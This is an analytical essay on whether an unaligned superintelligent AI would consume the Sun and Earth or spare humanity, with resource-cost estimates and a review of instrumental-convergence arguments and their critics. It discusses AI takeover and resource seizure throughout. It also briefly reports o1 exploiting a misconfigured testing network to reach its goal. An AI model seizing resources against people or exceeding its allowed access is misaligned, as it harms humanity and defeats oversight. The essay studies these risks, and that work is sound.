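Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued in *On Eating the Sun* (2025) that an advanced AI would value the Sun mainly as building material, rather than as a power source, which is how a Dyson swarm uses it. Lloyd's limits on speed and memory grow with a computer's energy, nearly all of which is in its mass, while reversible computing reduces the power the computer needs. An AI would therefore need far more energy in the form of material for computers than as power to run them. The Sun contains most of the mass within four light years, so Taylor expects an AI to turn at least half of the Sun into machines, probably within the next 10,000 years.

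The law of friction shows how matter can replace power. Suppose a computer has N parts, each performing one operation every τ seconds and wasting a/τ joules each time. It performs R = N/τ operations per second and uses a power of P = aR²/N. Turned round, this gives

R = √(PN/a)

With four times as many parts and the same power, the computer can perform twice as many operations per second, because each part can run at half its former speed and waste half as much energy per operation. An AI with a fixed power supply can therefore still gain by adding hardware. Quadrupling the power instead of the number of parts would also double the computing rate.

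The gain has a limit, because every extra part also needs power to correct its errors. If correction takes b watts per part, more hardware helps only while error correction uses less than half of the total power. Beyond that point, power is the limiting resource again. Taylor's argument therefore works best for hardware that makes very few errors. A computer with the mass of the Sun, working at Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, would perform about 2 × 10⁷⁰ operations per second. The Sun's present output, used at 300 kelvin, could erase only one bit for every 10²³ of those operations.

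The timetable also looks hard to meet. Removing half the Sun's matter against its gravity would take more energy than the Sun gives off in ten million years. To finish within 10,000 years, an AI would need a much stronger source of power, such as fusing some of the extracted hydrogen in its own reactors, and a way to get rid of the heat. The Sun is also nearly all hydrogen and helium, which are poor materials for any computer people know how to build. *On Eating the Sun* offers no engineering plan and relies on technology improving until the project is possible. Taylor suggests that a planet's worth of computers could work out how, and mentions Earth as a source of them.

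Taylor considers whether the AIs of that time might choose to leave the Sun alone. If several were competing, those with more machines would have an advantage, so each would have reason to build quickly. A single AI in control, or a group that acted as one, could be more careful about decisions that are hard to reverse. Taylor expects it to take the Sun apart anyway, since it could convert the machines into something else later. Here Taylor assumes that nothing about the Sun is worth keeping for its own sake, and ignores that leaving the hydrogen where it is would also keep other uses open.

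### Whether to wait for a colder universe

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a joule seems to allow more computation in a colder universe. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, conclude that an advanced civilisation would do best to gather its resources early and then wait for the universe to cool. They use this to explain why we see no aliens, who may be aestivating (sleeping through a hot season).

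The temperature of the cosmic background halves whenever the expansion of space doubles distances. By one calculation, it will reach its final value of 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. Each joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. If that is right, converting the mass of Earth alone to energy at that time would power more computation than converting the whole observable universe now.

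Sandberg and colleagues concluded that reversible computing wouldn't remove the reason to wait, since even a reversible computer has to correct errors. They also accept that the full factor of 10³⁰ is unrealistic. Below about a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, which the background will reach in some 270 billion years, quantum effects make bits fail and further cooling no longer protects them. Starting then would still allow nearly 300 million times as much computation as starting now. A civilisation that controlled a supercluster of galaxies would run on about 10 billion watts, the output of a few large power stations, but could keep going for more than 10⁴⁴ years.

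Bennett and colleagues reply that the argument rests on the false assumption that the entropy from erasing bits has to go into the cosmic background. If it did, the background's temperature would determine how much energy it takes to erase a bit. But entropy can go into any system that isn't already at its maximum entropy, and the universe has many of these, such as hot stars near cold planets. The resource that a computer uses up is this shortfall from maximum entropy, which physicists call negentropy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, however warm the background is.

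Two equal blocks of matter show how this works. Let each have a heat capacity C, and let them start at temperatures T₁ and T₂. Heat flowing from the hot block to the cold one can drive an engine, which powers a machine that erases bits and moves their entropy into the cold block. This can continue until both blocks reach the average temperature T. By then the machine has erased

C ln(T²/T₁T₂) / (k ln 2) bits

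This formula does not include the background temperature, so the number is the same today as in a trillion years. As long as no heat leaks into space, the civilisation also loses nothing it could have gained later.

Waiting does pay once all the matter within reach has come to a single temperature and can no longer drive an engine by itself. The only difference left to exploit is then between that matter and the cooling background. If the matter is at T_R and the background at T, the civilisation can erase

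(C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)) bits

It would gain about 3,200 times as much by waiting until the background was a thousandth as warm as the matter as by acting when the background was half as warm. It would gain almost nothing by using each small drop in temperature as soon as it happened. Even at this stage, Bennett and colleagues say, it could avoid waiting by building insulated containers around patches of background radiation and putting entropy there. It would have to wait only after running out of matter for the containers.

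The reply is right that the original argument wrongly treats a store of energy as if all of it could do work and none of it could absorb entropy, which is not true of any large store in nature. Sandberg confirmed that the critics had summarised his argument fairly. However, both sides simplify the cosmic background, and Bennett and colleagues warn that its limited supply of photons might invalidate their own conclusions too.

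Using resources early without loss would be difficult in practice. An ordinary Dyson swarm sacrifices later gains by radiating its waste heat into space. A patient AI would have to put its entropy into matter it controlled and keep that matter insulated. It would also have reason to work slowly to reduce friction, but it could begin at once and make up for the slow speed with more hardware.

On both views, an AI that wants as much computation as possible should take control of matter early. Sandberg and colleagues argue that expansion and rivals would otherwise put that matter out of reach. The reply adds another reason, which is that even cold, inert matter is useful for insulation and containers. An AI that followed Sandberg and colleagues would then wait, and it could let the stars burn for a trillion years because starlight carries away so little of their mass. An AI that accepted the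 reply would instead use its matter as soon as it could, and would have no thermodynamic reason to leave any of it idle.

A waiting AI might also interfere with the inhabitants of its territory. Sandberg and colleagues say that a waiting civilisation would have to limit the technology of any younger civilisation that arose inside its borders, or eventually bring it into its own system.

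## What it would cost an AI to leave people alive

An AI that kept people alive would give up some power, matter and time. The power and matter are easy to calculate, and they are tiny compared with what is available in the universe. The lost time is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much an AI would have to slow down to keep Earth fit for people. But time matters most, because galaxies move out of reach while the AI waits.

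### Food and sunlight

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. Yudkowsky uses this figure to show how little power it would take to keep everyone alive. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so people's bodies need about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its output.

That figure includes the energy in food but not the sunlight needed to grow it. If crops turned 1 per cent of the light that fell on them into food, feeding everyone would take 80 trillion watts of sunlight. Adding the 20 trillion watts that humanity uses for everything else brings the total to 100 trillion, only 3 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output.

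Leaving Earth all of its sunlight costs much more, because most of that light falls on oceans, deserts and ice. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius R of 6,370 kilometres at a distance d of 150 million kilometres. Its share of the sky is the area of the disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius d:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to $77 out of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune.

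To lose only that much, a Dyson swarm would need a gap that follows Earth. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does (at Mercury's distance, one circuit takes 88 days), so they would repeatedly pass between Earth and the Sun. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this gap is physically possible but point out that maintaining it would take effort. Each collector would have to move aside or turn edge-on whenever it was about to shade Earth.

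A cruder rule would be for every collector to turn edge-on whenever it crossed the plane of Earth's orbit, wherever Earth happened to be. This would keep open a band as wide as Earth and as long as its orbit:

(2R × 2πd) / 4πd² = R / d = 4 × 10⁻⁵

Leaving the band unshaded would lose the AI nearly 100,000 times as much power as the moving gap. The AI couldn't simply keep the band empty, because anything orbiting the Sun crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice on each circuit. It would choose the band only if timing each collector separately was more trouble than losing one part in 25,000 of its power.

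Both calculations treat the Sun as a point, but it is 109 times as wide as Earth. Light from its edges reaches us at a slant, so collectors near the Sun must leave a wider opening. At Mercury's distance, the moving gap would take up about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm and the band about 0.7 per cent. But most of the light passing through would miss Earth, and the AI could catch it with extra collectors beyond Earth's orbit, where they would never shade us. With enough of those, the loss would fall back to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the least the AI could give up while leaving Earth its full sunlight.

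Letting sunlight through the swarm would not by itself keep Earth habitable. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains that a swarm has to radiate all its energy as waste heat unless it sends the energy out in another form, such as radio waves. If a complete swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power as it does now, but as infrared. The planet might not freeze, as Soares expects it to, but it would be dark and its plants would die. If the AI then opened a gap for sunlight, Earth would receive about twice as much power as it does now, which would warm it by around 50 degrees Celsius before any feedbacks.

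Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that the infrared would cook Earth unless the AI aimed it carefully. One remedy is to release the heat elsewhere. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) describes a swarm that sends its power, perhaps by laser, to distant factories, which give off the heat from their work. The collectors would still produce some heat, which the AI would have to direct away from Earth. This would take extra hardware and planning, but little of the Sun's power.

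### Earth as building material

Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, which is about 3 millionths of the mass of the solar system and about one part in 450 of the mass of the planets. The Sun makes up nearly all of the first total, and Jupiter makes up most of the second. But Earth is half the mass of the four rocky planets. An AI that left Earth alone would therefore lose very little hydrogen, but it would lose half of the most accessible supply of rock and metal.

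Earth's material is also harder to extract. Pulling the planet apart against its gravity would take about 2.5 × 10³² joules, roughly what the Sun emits in a week. Per kilogram, that is nearly eight times the energy needed to dismantle Mercury. Mercury alone has more than enough material for a swarm, so an AI would need Earth's only to build something larger.

Earth's share of the available resources is far smaller if we count those beyond the solar system. Ord puts the mass and energy of the affectable universe at about 10⁵³ kilograms, of which 69 per cent is dark energy. Dark matter and thin gas between galaxies make up 98 per cent of the matter, and a civilisation may never find a way to use them. That leaves about 6 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms, of which Earth is 10⁻²⁶.

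Living things also contain fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he had not checked the figure for years. Even if that held for the planet's entire surface, burning the whole biosphere would yield less energy than the Sun emits in a thousandth of a second. The fuel could matter only to an AI that did not yet capture much of the Sun's output.

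### The price of a month

At the rate of loss Ord gives, one part in 5 billion a year, an AI that delayed for a month would lose 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of everything reachable, or roughly a quarter of a galaxy.

Sparing people could delay an AI's expansion, because the fastest way to expand may be to fill Earth with industry at once, regardless of the effects on the oceans and climate. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans physically alive would cause a delay of less than a month, and very probably less than a year. In his reply to Soares, Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He added that on the views common at MIRI, which he found implausible, it should be only hours or days. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* also thought the main loss would come from not turning Earth into industry immediately, and that leaving the Sun intact would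 matter little by comparison.

None of them calculated the delay, but a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose that the AI's industry doubles every D months, and that protecting Earth leaves it with only 1/k as much industry to start from. It then needs log₂ k extra doublings to catch up, which gives a delay of

D log₂ k

If the AI had to start with a thousandth of the industry, it would need ten extra doublings, which would take ten weeks if its industry doubled every week. On Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule for dismantling Mercury, where the swarm doubles about every eight months, those doublings would take seven years. A delay of only one month therefore requires either very fast growth or fairly mild restrictions. But even with a seven-year delay, the AI would lose only about 1.4 billionths of the reachable universe.

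An AI would lose more by delaying if other civilisations were also claiming territory. If Hanson and colleagues are right that we would meet expanding neighbours in 200 million to 2 billion years, an AI that delayed by a month would lose between 6 × 10⁻¹¹ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the territory it could otherwise claim. If it delayed by a year, it would lose up to 7.5 × 10⁻⁹.

### One scale for all four

The table gives each loss as a share of the solar system and as a share of the affectable universe. Power is given as a share of the output of the Sun or of all reachable stars, and Earth's material as a share of the mass of the solar system or of the usable matter within reach. For an AI that never leaves the solar system, the month is given as a share of the roughly 5 billion years for which the Sun will keep shining much as it does now.

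| What the AI gives up | Share of the solar system | Share of the affectable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 800 gigawatts for human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Earth's sunlight, through a gap that follows it | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Earth's sunlight, through a band along its orbit | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Earth's material | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻²⁶ |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Leaving people alive would reduce the total resources an AI could reach mainly by delaying its expansion, and the other losses are tiny by comparison. If the AI gave up Earth's sunlight for good, it would lose as much as if it started expanding a trillionth of a second late. Giving up all of Earth's material would be equivalent to a delay of about two billionths of a second. Debates about leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm to let sunlight reach Earth therefore concern a very small part of the total loss.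 Christiano made this point when he called damage to Earth's climate from rapid industrialisation much more important than the swarm.

The calculations also support Greenblatt's estimate that preserving Earth would probably take less than one billionth of the resources that AIs will eventually control. An AI would lose about a billionth of those resources if it were delayed by five years. His estimate would be too low if protecting Earth delayed the AI for longer than that, or for more than about two months if neighbours were close.

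The losses rank differently for an AI that could use only the solar system. By coincidence, a month's delay would still lose it the same share of its resources, because the fraction of the Sun's remaining life that passes each year is close to the fraction of the reachable universe that Ord calculates is lost each year. But leaving Earth its sunlight would lose the AI as much as a delay of more than two years, and leaving Earth's material unused would lose it thousands of times more than that. In total, preserving the planet would mean giving up about three millionths of the AI's resources, well over Greenblatt's billionth, and a far larger share if the AI counted only rock and metal.

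The value of Earth's sunlight to an AI therefore depends on the total it is compared with. Yudkowsky's $77 is a share of the Sun's output. If Arnault's fortune stood for all the starlight within reach, Earth's sunlight would be worth about a billionth of a billionth of a dollar, and a month's delay would be worth about $3. Yudkowsky's point doesn't depend on the amount, since he argues that being rich doesn't give anyone a reason to pay for something they don't want.

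A month's delay would lose an AI about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the affectable universe, which has between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars by Ord's count. The loss is therefore between 17 billion and 1.7 trillion stars. Even the lower figure is about two stars for each person alive. The same fraction of the world economy is about $1,700 a year, going by Christiano's figure of $100 a year for one trillionth. An AI would consider the loss trivial if it judged by the share, but not if it considered what else it could do with 17 billion stars.

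### Earth, shelters or uploads

Greenblatt ranks three ways to keep people alive by the resources they would take. Preserving Earth without catastrophic damage would take the most. Keeping people's bodies alive while wrecking the planet would take less, and scanning people's brains and keeping them only as uploads (minds that run on computers) would take the least. He estimates that uploads would need about a trillionth of all resources, or possibly less. He gives no separate figure for keeping people in shelters.

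Shelters would take little power and material. If each person's shelter took 1,000 tons of material, housing eight billion people would use about a billionth of Earth's mass. The AI could then boil the oceans or strip the crust outside. Its main loss would again be time, because it would have to build the shelters and move everyone into them before conditions outside became lethal. It could avoid nearly all of that delay by sheltering only ten thousand people, which would prevent extinction, but almost everyone would die.

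The advantage of uploads is that the AI could store the scans, expand as fast as it liked and run them later, so it would not have to keep anywhere habitable in the meantime. Uploads could use more or less power than living people, but the difference is negligible on a cosmic scale either way. At the efficiency Sharma assumes for present hardware, running the equivalent of one human brain takes about 10,000 watts, a hundred times as much as a body. Computers near the Landauer limit would need only a few hundredths of a watt.

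Delaying expansion by just under two days would lose the AI a trillionth of the reachable universe. If expansion had to wait until everyone had been scanned, the AI would have to scan about 50,000 people a second to lose no more than that. The scanning could take longer if the AI kept building at the same time. But scanning people, the option that uses the fewest resources, may not count as survival. Greenblatt counts uploading someone without consent as killing them, unless they would accept it on reflection, and many people would refuse.

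### What the sums leave out

Surviving humans might get in the AI's way. Soares argues that a humanity that has built one superintelligence could build another, and that taking people apart looks easier than watching them closely enough to prevent that. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and bring the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion. Another commenter in the same discussion suggested assigning several superintelligent AI police to every person, which would take an amount of energy that is not large compared with what people's bodies use.

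With present hardware, one guard with the computing power of a human brain would use a hundred times as much energy as the person it watched, but a guard for each person on Earth would still take only 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output. The risk that remained despite the guards could matter more. If sparing humans left a one-in-a-billion chance that the AI would lose everything, the expected loss would be a billionth of its resources, about 60 times the loss from a month's delay. Christiano's "serious trouble" need not mean losing everything, and an AI that already controlled the solar system would have little to fear from people without computers. Still, how much the AI would lose by sparing humans could depend more on this probability than on any quantity in the table, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

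Planning around people also takes computation. A commenter on *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* argues that working out how much sunlight to leave humanity might use more of an AI's resources than giving up the sunlight would. Humans would be an extra constraint in its models and designs, ruling out shortcuts that save computing time, and this would matter most at the beginning, when humanity was largest relative to the AI. The comment gives no numbers. An overhead confined to the solar system would be negligible against the affectable universe, and it's hard to see why machines in another galaxy would need to allow for people on Earth. However, if concern for humans made all of an AI's work less efficient by even one part in 60 billion, the AI would lose as much as it would from the month's delay.

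The same commenter expects people to need more resources as humanity does better. The 800-gigawatt figure assumes the population stays at eight billion. If it grew by 1 per cent a year, people's bodies alone would need as much power as all the sunlight that reaches Earth after about 1,200 years, and the Sun's whole output after about 3,400. An AI could keep the power requirement low only by limiting how far humanity expanded.

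Finally, the share of galaxies lost to a delay shows how much the delay matters only if the AI doesn't care when it gets them. Greenblatt makes an exception for impatient AIs, to which a month's delay might matter by more than one part in a million. Even mild impatience would be enough, since an AI that valued everything 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait would lose about 0.4 per cent of its future's value by waiting a month, more than 200 million times the share of galaxies lost. In a race between several AIs, one that paused for a month might lose most of its share to the others, even though the total available to them all would hardly change.

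## The case that limited resources make an unaligned AI our competitor

Sparing humanity would take a minute share of what an AI could reach, and most people who expect an unaligned AI to take Earth anyway accept this. They reply that the AI would need a reason to give up even a minute share, and that it probably wouldn't have one. Their argument has four premises:

- The supply of matter and energy within reach is finite.
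- At least one of the AI's goals can always be served a little better with more.
- None of the AI's goals gives people any weight.
- The AI is strong enough to take what it wants.

Proponents of this argument conclude that the AI would use Earth along with everything else, even if it didn't dislike people or want Earth in particular. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how conflict could arise when the AI diverts resources that people depend on, perhaps by covering the planet with data centres and power plants. Property law would not protect anyone. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), an AI far more capable than humans would take any useful resources they held.

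### What the billionaire analogy refutes

Yudkowsky wrote the best-known version of the argument in a 2024 Twitter thread, which MIRI republished as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering "effective accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and often say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but you would be unwise to count on it.

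In a closing note, Yudkowsky says that the analogy refutes only the argument that humanity is safe because the solar system is large. The outcome depends on the AI's preferences. An AI that cared about people could keep them all alive on a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth, even in a small solar system, while a large solar system would give an indifferent AI no reason to start caring.

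The analogy doesn't show that an AI wouldn't care. Yudkowsky believes that nobody knows how to make one care, but he calls this "a different and longer argument". He also argues that people could not trade for their sunlight, a question that belongs with the case for abundance.

One objection is that Arnault does give money to charity, so anyone who expected a rich man to give something away would have been right. Yudkowsky replies that he never denied this. Even if Arnault gave away his whole fortune in random gifts of $77, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them. There are far more possible uses for $77 than that, so any particular use would very probably go unfunded.

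But one reader suggested an analogy closer to humanity's position, in which you own a company that makes $77 a year, and Arnault seizes it and builds it into one that makes $170 billion. You then ask for $77 a year so that you don't starve. Most people would expect him to agree, because you are asking to keep something you already had and he owes his fortune to you. However, this assumes Arnault has a motive such as gratitude or a sense of fairness, and the original analogy was about an agent without one.

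### Why the AI would want the last of the sunlight

The argument also depends on the AI continuing to acquire resources, since one content with a few gigawatts would have no use for Earth's share. Yudkowsky's simplest reason to expect such an AI is commercial. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Modest AIs would therefore not protect anyone from a later, ambitious one.

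Yudkowsky also argues that training an AI to solve harder problems teaches it to persist. His example is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured part of the testing system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. He compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without feeling anything about pawns. A version that gave pawns away once it was sure of winning would be more complicated to build.

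This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence that it can produce an unlimited demand for resources, because o1's task had a definite end. Yudkowsky's argument for unlimited demand is more abstract. He argues that if training gives an AI a hundred assorted goals, at least one will probably cover enough of the world that a little more energy always helps. One such goal is enough to make enclosing the whole Sun worthwhile, even if the other 99 are easy to satisfy. Whether developers could build an AI whose goals have limits is a separate question.

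### Why Earth would not be an exception

Yudkowsky and Soares develop the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that the AI would start on Earth, where it could boil the oceans to cool its computers and turn the planet's material into probes. Holding back would slow it down. Later it might lift matter out of the Sun to fuse in more efficient power plants. This, like a Dyson swarm, would leave Earth too little sunlight unless the AI took extra steps to provide it.

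They also give everyday examples of cheap things that nobody does. Keeping a pile of 41 stones in your house would cost you almost nothing, but you probably don't have one. Most people could easily spare enough sugar to keep the nearest anthill well fed, but they don't do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI would spare 800 gigawatts for people's bodies only if it cared about that outcome, or its consequences, more than anything else it could do with the power. This condition is less demanding than it sounds, because the competing uses would be small too. If the AI valued every watt equally, any other use of 800 gigawatts would be worth only two parts in a thousand trillion of what it got from the Sun. If it valued some projects more than others, it would power the most valuable first, and keeping people alive would compete only with the least valuable. An AI with even a faint preference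 for keeping people alive might therefore do so. The examples of the stones and the anthill support the conclusion only if the AI has no such preference, or one weaker than its interest in its least important project.

### A universe divided into regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. An action can change the region's state, and it can use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, it scores the result by adding up the value it places on the final state of each region:

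U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term is the same whatever state the region ends in. Such a region can still matter to the agent as a source of supplies for other regions.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources the agent puts in and at some point yields extra. They prove three results about cheap lunches:

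- If the agent is indifferent to a region and can take a cheap lunch there without disturbing its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region.
- If those resources would also let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, every one of its best plans takes resources from the region.
- If the agent does care about the region, every best plan still takes resources from it, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most that the region's state could matter to the agent.

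Suppose an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. It has 100 units of energy in space, and each unit makes one paperclip. It can also strip Earth, which takes 10 units and yields 30. It makes 100 paperclips if it leaves Earth alone and 100 − 10 + 30 = 120 if it strips Earth. The table shows how this result changes when we vary one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Value if it leaves Earth alone | Value if it strips Earth | What the AI does |
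|---|---|---|---|
| Spends 10 units, gets 30 | 100 | 120 | Strips it |
| The same, but starts with a million units | 1,000,000 | 1,000,020 | Strips it |
| Spends 40 units, gets 30 | 100 | 90 | Leaves it alone |
| Spends 10, gets 30, values an intact Earth at 5 paperclips | 105 | 120 | Strips it |
| Spends 10, gets 30, values an intact Earth at 25 paperclips | 125 | 120 | Leaves it alone |
| Spends 10, gets 30, has no use for more than 100 paperclips | 100 | 100 | Either |

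The second row gives the model's counterargument to Tipler, whom Benson-Tilsen and Soares name as an opponent. Extra resources in space add the same amount to both options, so they don't affect the choice. The AI would leave Earth alone if taking it used more resources than it yielded, as the third row shows, or if the AI valued an intact Earth at 25 paperclips, however many resources it had.

The model also allows for trade. If people offered the AI 15 units for something it used 3 units to provide, it would gain 12 from the deal, but it would refuse because it could gain 20 by force. If people could resist well enough that stripping Earth took 22 units instead of 10, the AI would gain only 8 by force, and it would trade. In this model, then, the premise that the AI is strong enough to take what it wants means that it gains more by force than from the best deal people can offer.

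### How much the model proves

The theorems show that the agent takes something from a region, not that it takes everything. An AI that put a few solar panels in a desert would satisfy them. To show that it would strip the whole planet, we can treat each square kilometre of Earth as a separate region and apply the second theorem to each. The AI will then take from every square kilometre that adds something useful to what it gets from all the others. This works only if the AI's goals can always use more.

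Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate complete stripping with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives no weight to the region where people live, and there are enough 0s elsewhere to change into 1s, it burns every bit in that region except perhaps one. If it gives the region some weight, it turns the 0s into 1s or burns them. In both cases, people who liked their pattern of 0s and 1s lose it.

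This second result depends on which preferences the agent can have. An agent that counts 1s can't prefer that a region be the way its inhabitants want it. If it could, the third theorem would apply, and a strong enough preference would protect them. The Bit Universe still shows that caring about a place is different from caring about what its inhabitants want. An AI that valued Earth for its own purposes could be as dangerous to people as one that ignored it.

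Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that Earth would take more resources to exploit than it yields, because sunlight and living matter make the planet's surface rich in energy. The planet's rock would also yield more energy than lifting it takes. Taking Earth apart requires an average of about 42 million joules per kilogram. Solar collectors made from the rock could recover that energy in about 12 weeks, even if they stayed as far from the Sun as Earth is, assuming they were as heavy and the machinery as inefficient as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury. Once the collectors caught all the Sun's light, adding more would gain nothing, and the AI would need another use for the rock, such as building computers.

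Physical obstacles are therefore unlikely to protect Earth. Human resistance might, but only while people could still make the planet hard for the AI to seize.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is much simpler than a real AI. It finds the best possible plan, as if it knew everything, and it stands outside the world it acts on. The model's regions affect one another only through the agent's resources, whereas real places have no such boundaries. The model also doesn't properly account for rivals who plan for themselves. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an imperfect planner would still strip a region of its resources if it could work out how, but they can't say when a real system would start to do this.

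### Would most goals lead an AI to seek resources?

The regions model assumes an agent that is indifferent to Earth. The instrumental convergence thesis is broader, since it predicts that agents with almost any goals will try to acquire resources. Several philosophers have argued that its supporters have not shown this.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* distinguishes the claim that resources would be useful to an AI if it had them from the claim that it would be rational for the AI to pursue them, which people often confuse. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to build factories first.

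To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. The value she places on each possible outcome is drawn at random, with the same average for every outcome, and knowing one value doesn't help predict the others. Gallow proves that in any single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is seizing a planet.

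Gallow does find some biases. Sia tends to favour actions with more predictable results, and in many cases she prefers to keep her present desires. She also prefers to leave herself more choices. Suppose she is offered ten prizes, one a day, and can accept only one. If all ten are equally likely to be her favourite, there is a nine in ten chance that she will pass up the first and wait.

But keeping choices open is not the same as gaining resources, or even staying alive. If each round of Russian roulette that Sia survived gave her another choice, while a safe option ended the game, this bias would push her towards playing. Seizing power might give her more choices later, but it would also make the future less predictable. In an online discussion of an early draft, Gallow said it was hard to know which effect would be stronger.

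### A reply from decision theory

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how likely it can make each one. He proves that when one position offers every option that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also lets the agent improve its chances of getting whatever it might want, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Energy, money and computing power come close to having this effect, though Tarsney says that treating them this way idealises them a good deal.

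The two results are compatible because Gallow's equal odds apply to a choice between two fixed prospects, while Tarsney compares two positions from which the agent can make further choices. The remaining disagreement is about whether an AI could gain resources without giving anything up. Usually it couldn't, and Tarsney shows that in those cases the thesis often yields no prediction.

In one of his examples, an agent faces ten possible outcomes. It can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely, or it can raise the chance of any one to 1 in 4 and leave the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that likes everything except one disaster prefers to rule out the disaster, which guarantees it an outcome it likes instead of giving it an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second option, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Neither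 option provides more power in general, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

An AI that could gain almost complete control would not face this problem, because it could bring about nearly any outcome it wanted. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents, unless they expected to do very well without it or to lose a great deal by trying. The thesis would predict little in a world of many rivals where no one could hope to gain that much power. Tarsney's conclusion helps the scarcity argument, which is about an AI strong enough to take everything.

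Tarsney leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. Friends ordering a pizza could all have complete power over the toppings if each would go along with whatever anyone suggested. But a joule that runs the AI's computers can't also grow food, so the AI and humanity are rivals for the finite supply of energy and matter.

Gallow's random desires also differ from the indifference assumed in the scarcity argument. Sia will almost always have a preference between a world with people in it and an otherwise identical world without them, and she is equally likely to prefer either. An AI indifferent to people would have no such preference, so even if Gallow is right about Sia, it doesn't follow that an indifferent AI would leave Earth alone. Whether Gallow's conclusion applies to a real AI depends on which kind of agent training would produce, and Gallow thinks empirical research would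 answer that better than speculation. Gallow has invited critics to propose a better way of assigning probabilities to an AI's desires.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the same distinction between what is useful and what is rational, and also distinguishes degrees of power-seeking. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To show that AI threatens humanity's future, one must show that many kinds of AI would seek enough power to permanently disempower people, not just some power.

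Thorstad finds the theorems about regions plausible but unsurprising, since we already knew that an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly, just as he grinds up coffee beans every morning with no concern for their welfare. If an AI cared about people somewhat, he points out, its designers would choose how much weight to give the human region. With a large weight, the theorems predict that the AI would move resources towards people. Designers could also have the AI estimate the chance that people would find an action catastrophic, and rule out actions where that chance was too high.

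Benson-Tilsen and Soares could accept most of this. They too list choosing the right goals as a way to avoid the danger, along with not building agents that maximise anything, but they say nobody yet knows how to do either reliably. Thorstad's objection is therefore mainly about how likely developers are to build an unaligned AI, and does little to show that such an AI would spare Earth.

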